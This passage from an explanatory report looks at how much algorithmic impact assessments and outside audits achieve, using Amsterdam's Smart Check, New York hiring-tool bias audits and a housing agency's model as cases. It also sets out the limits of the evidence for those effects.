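Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Most of this presumably went on building the model rather than assessing it. The Participation Council gave its advice a year before the pilot, after three meetings, and the city could have saved some of that money if it had accepted the advice. The example suggests that an early assessment can save money if the organisation is willing to stop. However, the council might have been wrong, and a city that abandoned every project its critics disliked would miss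 some good ones.

Civil-society groups object more to firms and agencies assessing themselves. The problem starts when an organisation decides whether it needs an assessment at all. Dutch cities classify their own algorithms, and Bagchi found that some register parking-control systems while others with similar systems do not. US agencies can avoid an assessment by reclassifying a use, and New York employers can avoid one by deciding that their tool is out of scope.

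The New York comptroller's staff and the judges in *Bridges* both found problems that the organisations responsible had missed or denied, although neither group had built the system it examined. The usual objection to outside assessment, that outsiders know too little to do the work, is a good reason to let organisations write the first draft, but not to let them make the final judgement.

An outside reviewer provides weak protection, however, if the organisation selects and pays the reviewer and can withhold the report. Deloitte approved Smart Check. One auditor in New York declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when race or sex data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Every tool may have been good, or employers may not have published the failures. It would be better for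 a regulator to check a random sample of assessments, including decisions that no assessment was needed.

### What the evidence cannot show

None of these studies measures how much harm assessments prevent on average. That would require comparing similar systems with and without an assessment, which is hard because organisations do not choose at random which systems to assess.

Comparing assessed systems with others can understate or overstate the effect of assessment. The law requires assessments for high-risk systems, so assessed systems may cause more harm than others even if every assessment reduces harm. They may also attract more complaints because applicants have received a notice and know where to complain. Where assessment is voluntary, careful organisations are more likely to do it, and their systems might have caused less harm anyway.

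The known cases are not typical either. A team that drops a bad idea after an hour with the screening questions may leave no public record, so published cases probably miss some of the benefits. They also miss failures in organisations that refuse to disclose anything. Reporters who had fought for more than a year for similar material elsewhere got Amsterdam's documents almost immediately. A city this open is probably also more willing than most to stop a project.

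Even the effects of the tools are still under study. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a report on how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, nearly three years after the city began requiring bias audits. The report may show more about the tools' effects than about whether the audits made the tools fairer.

The housing agency has the same problem on a small scale. Its quarterly checks suggest that it wrongly refused about 90 applicants in its first year with the model, compared with about 125 a year under the old process. The director wants to credit the assessment. The statistician objects that the winter was mild, fewer boilers failed, and caseworkers had more time for each file.

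She suggests a more modest claim, that the assessment changed the agency's decisions. The agency can say this with some confidence because its records show that it had the model retrained, began phoning people for bank statements and paid for second reviews in response to particular findings in the assessment. It cannot say how many of the 35 fewer wrongful refusals were due to those changes.
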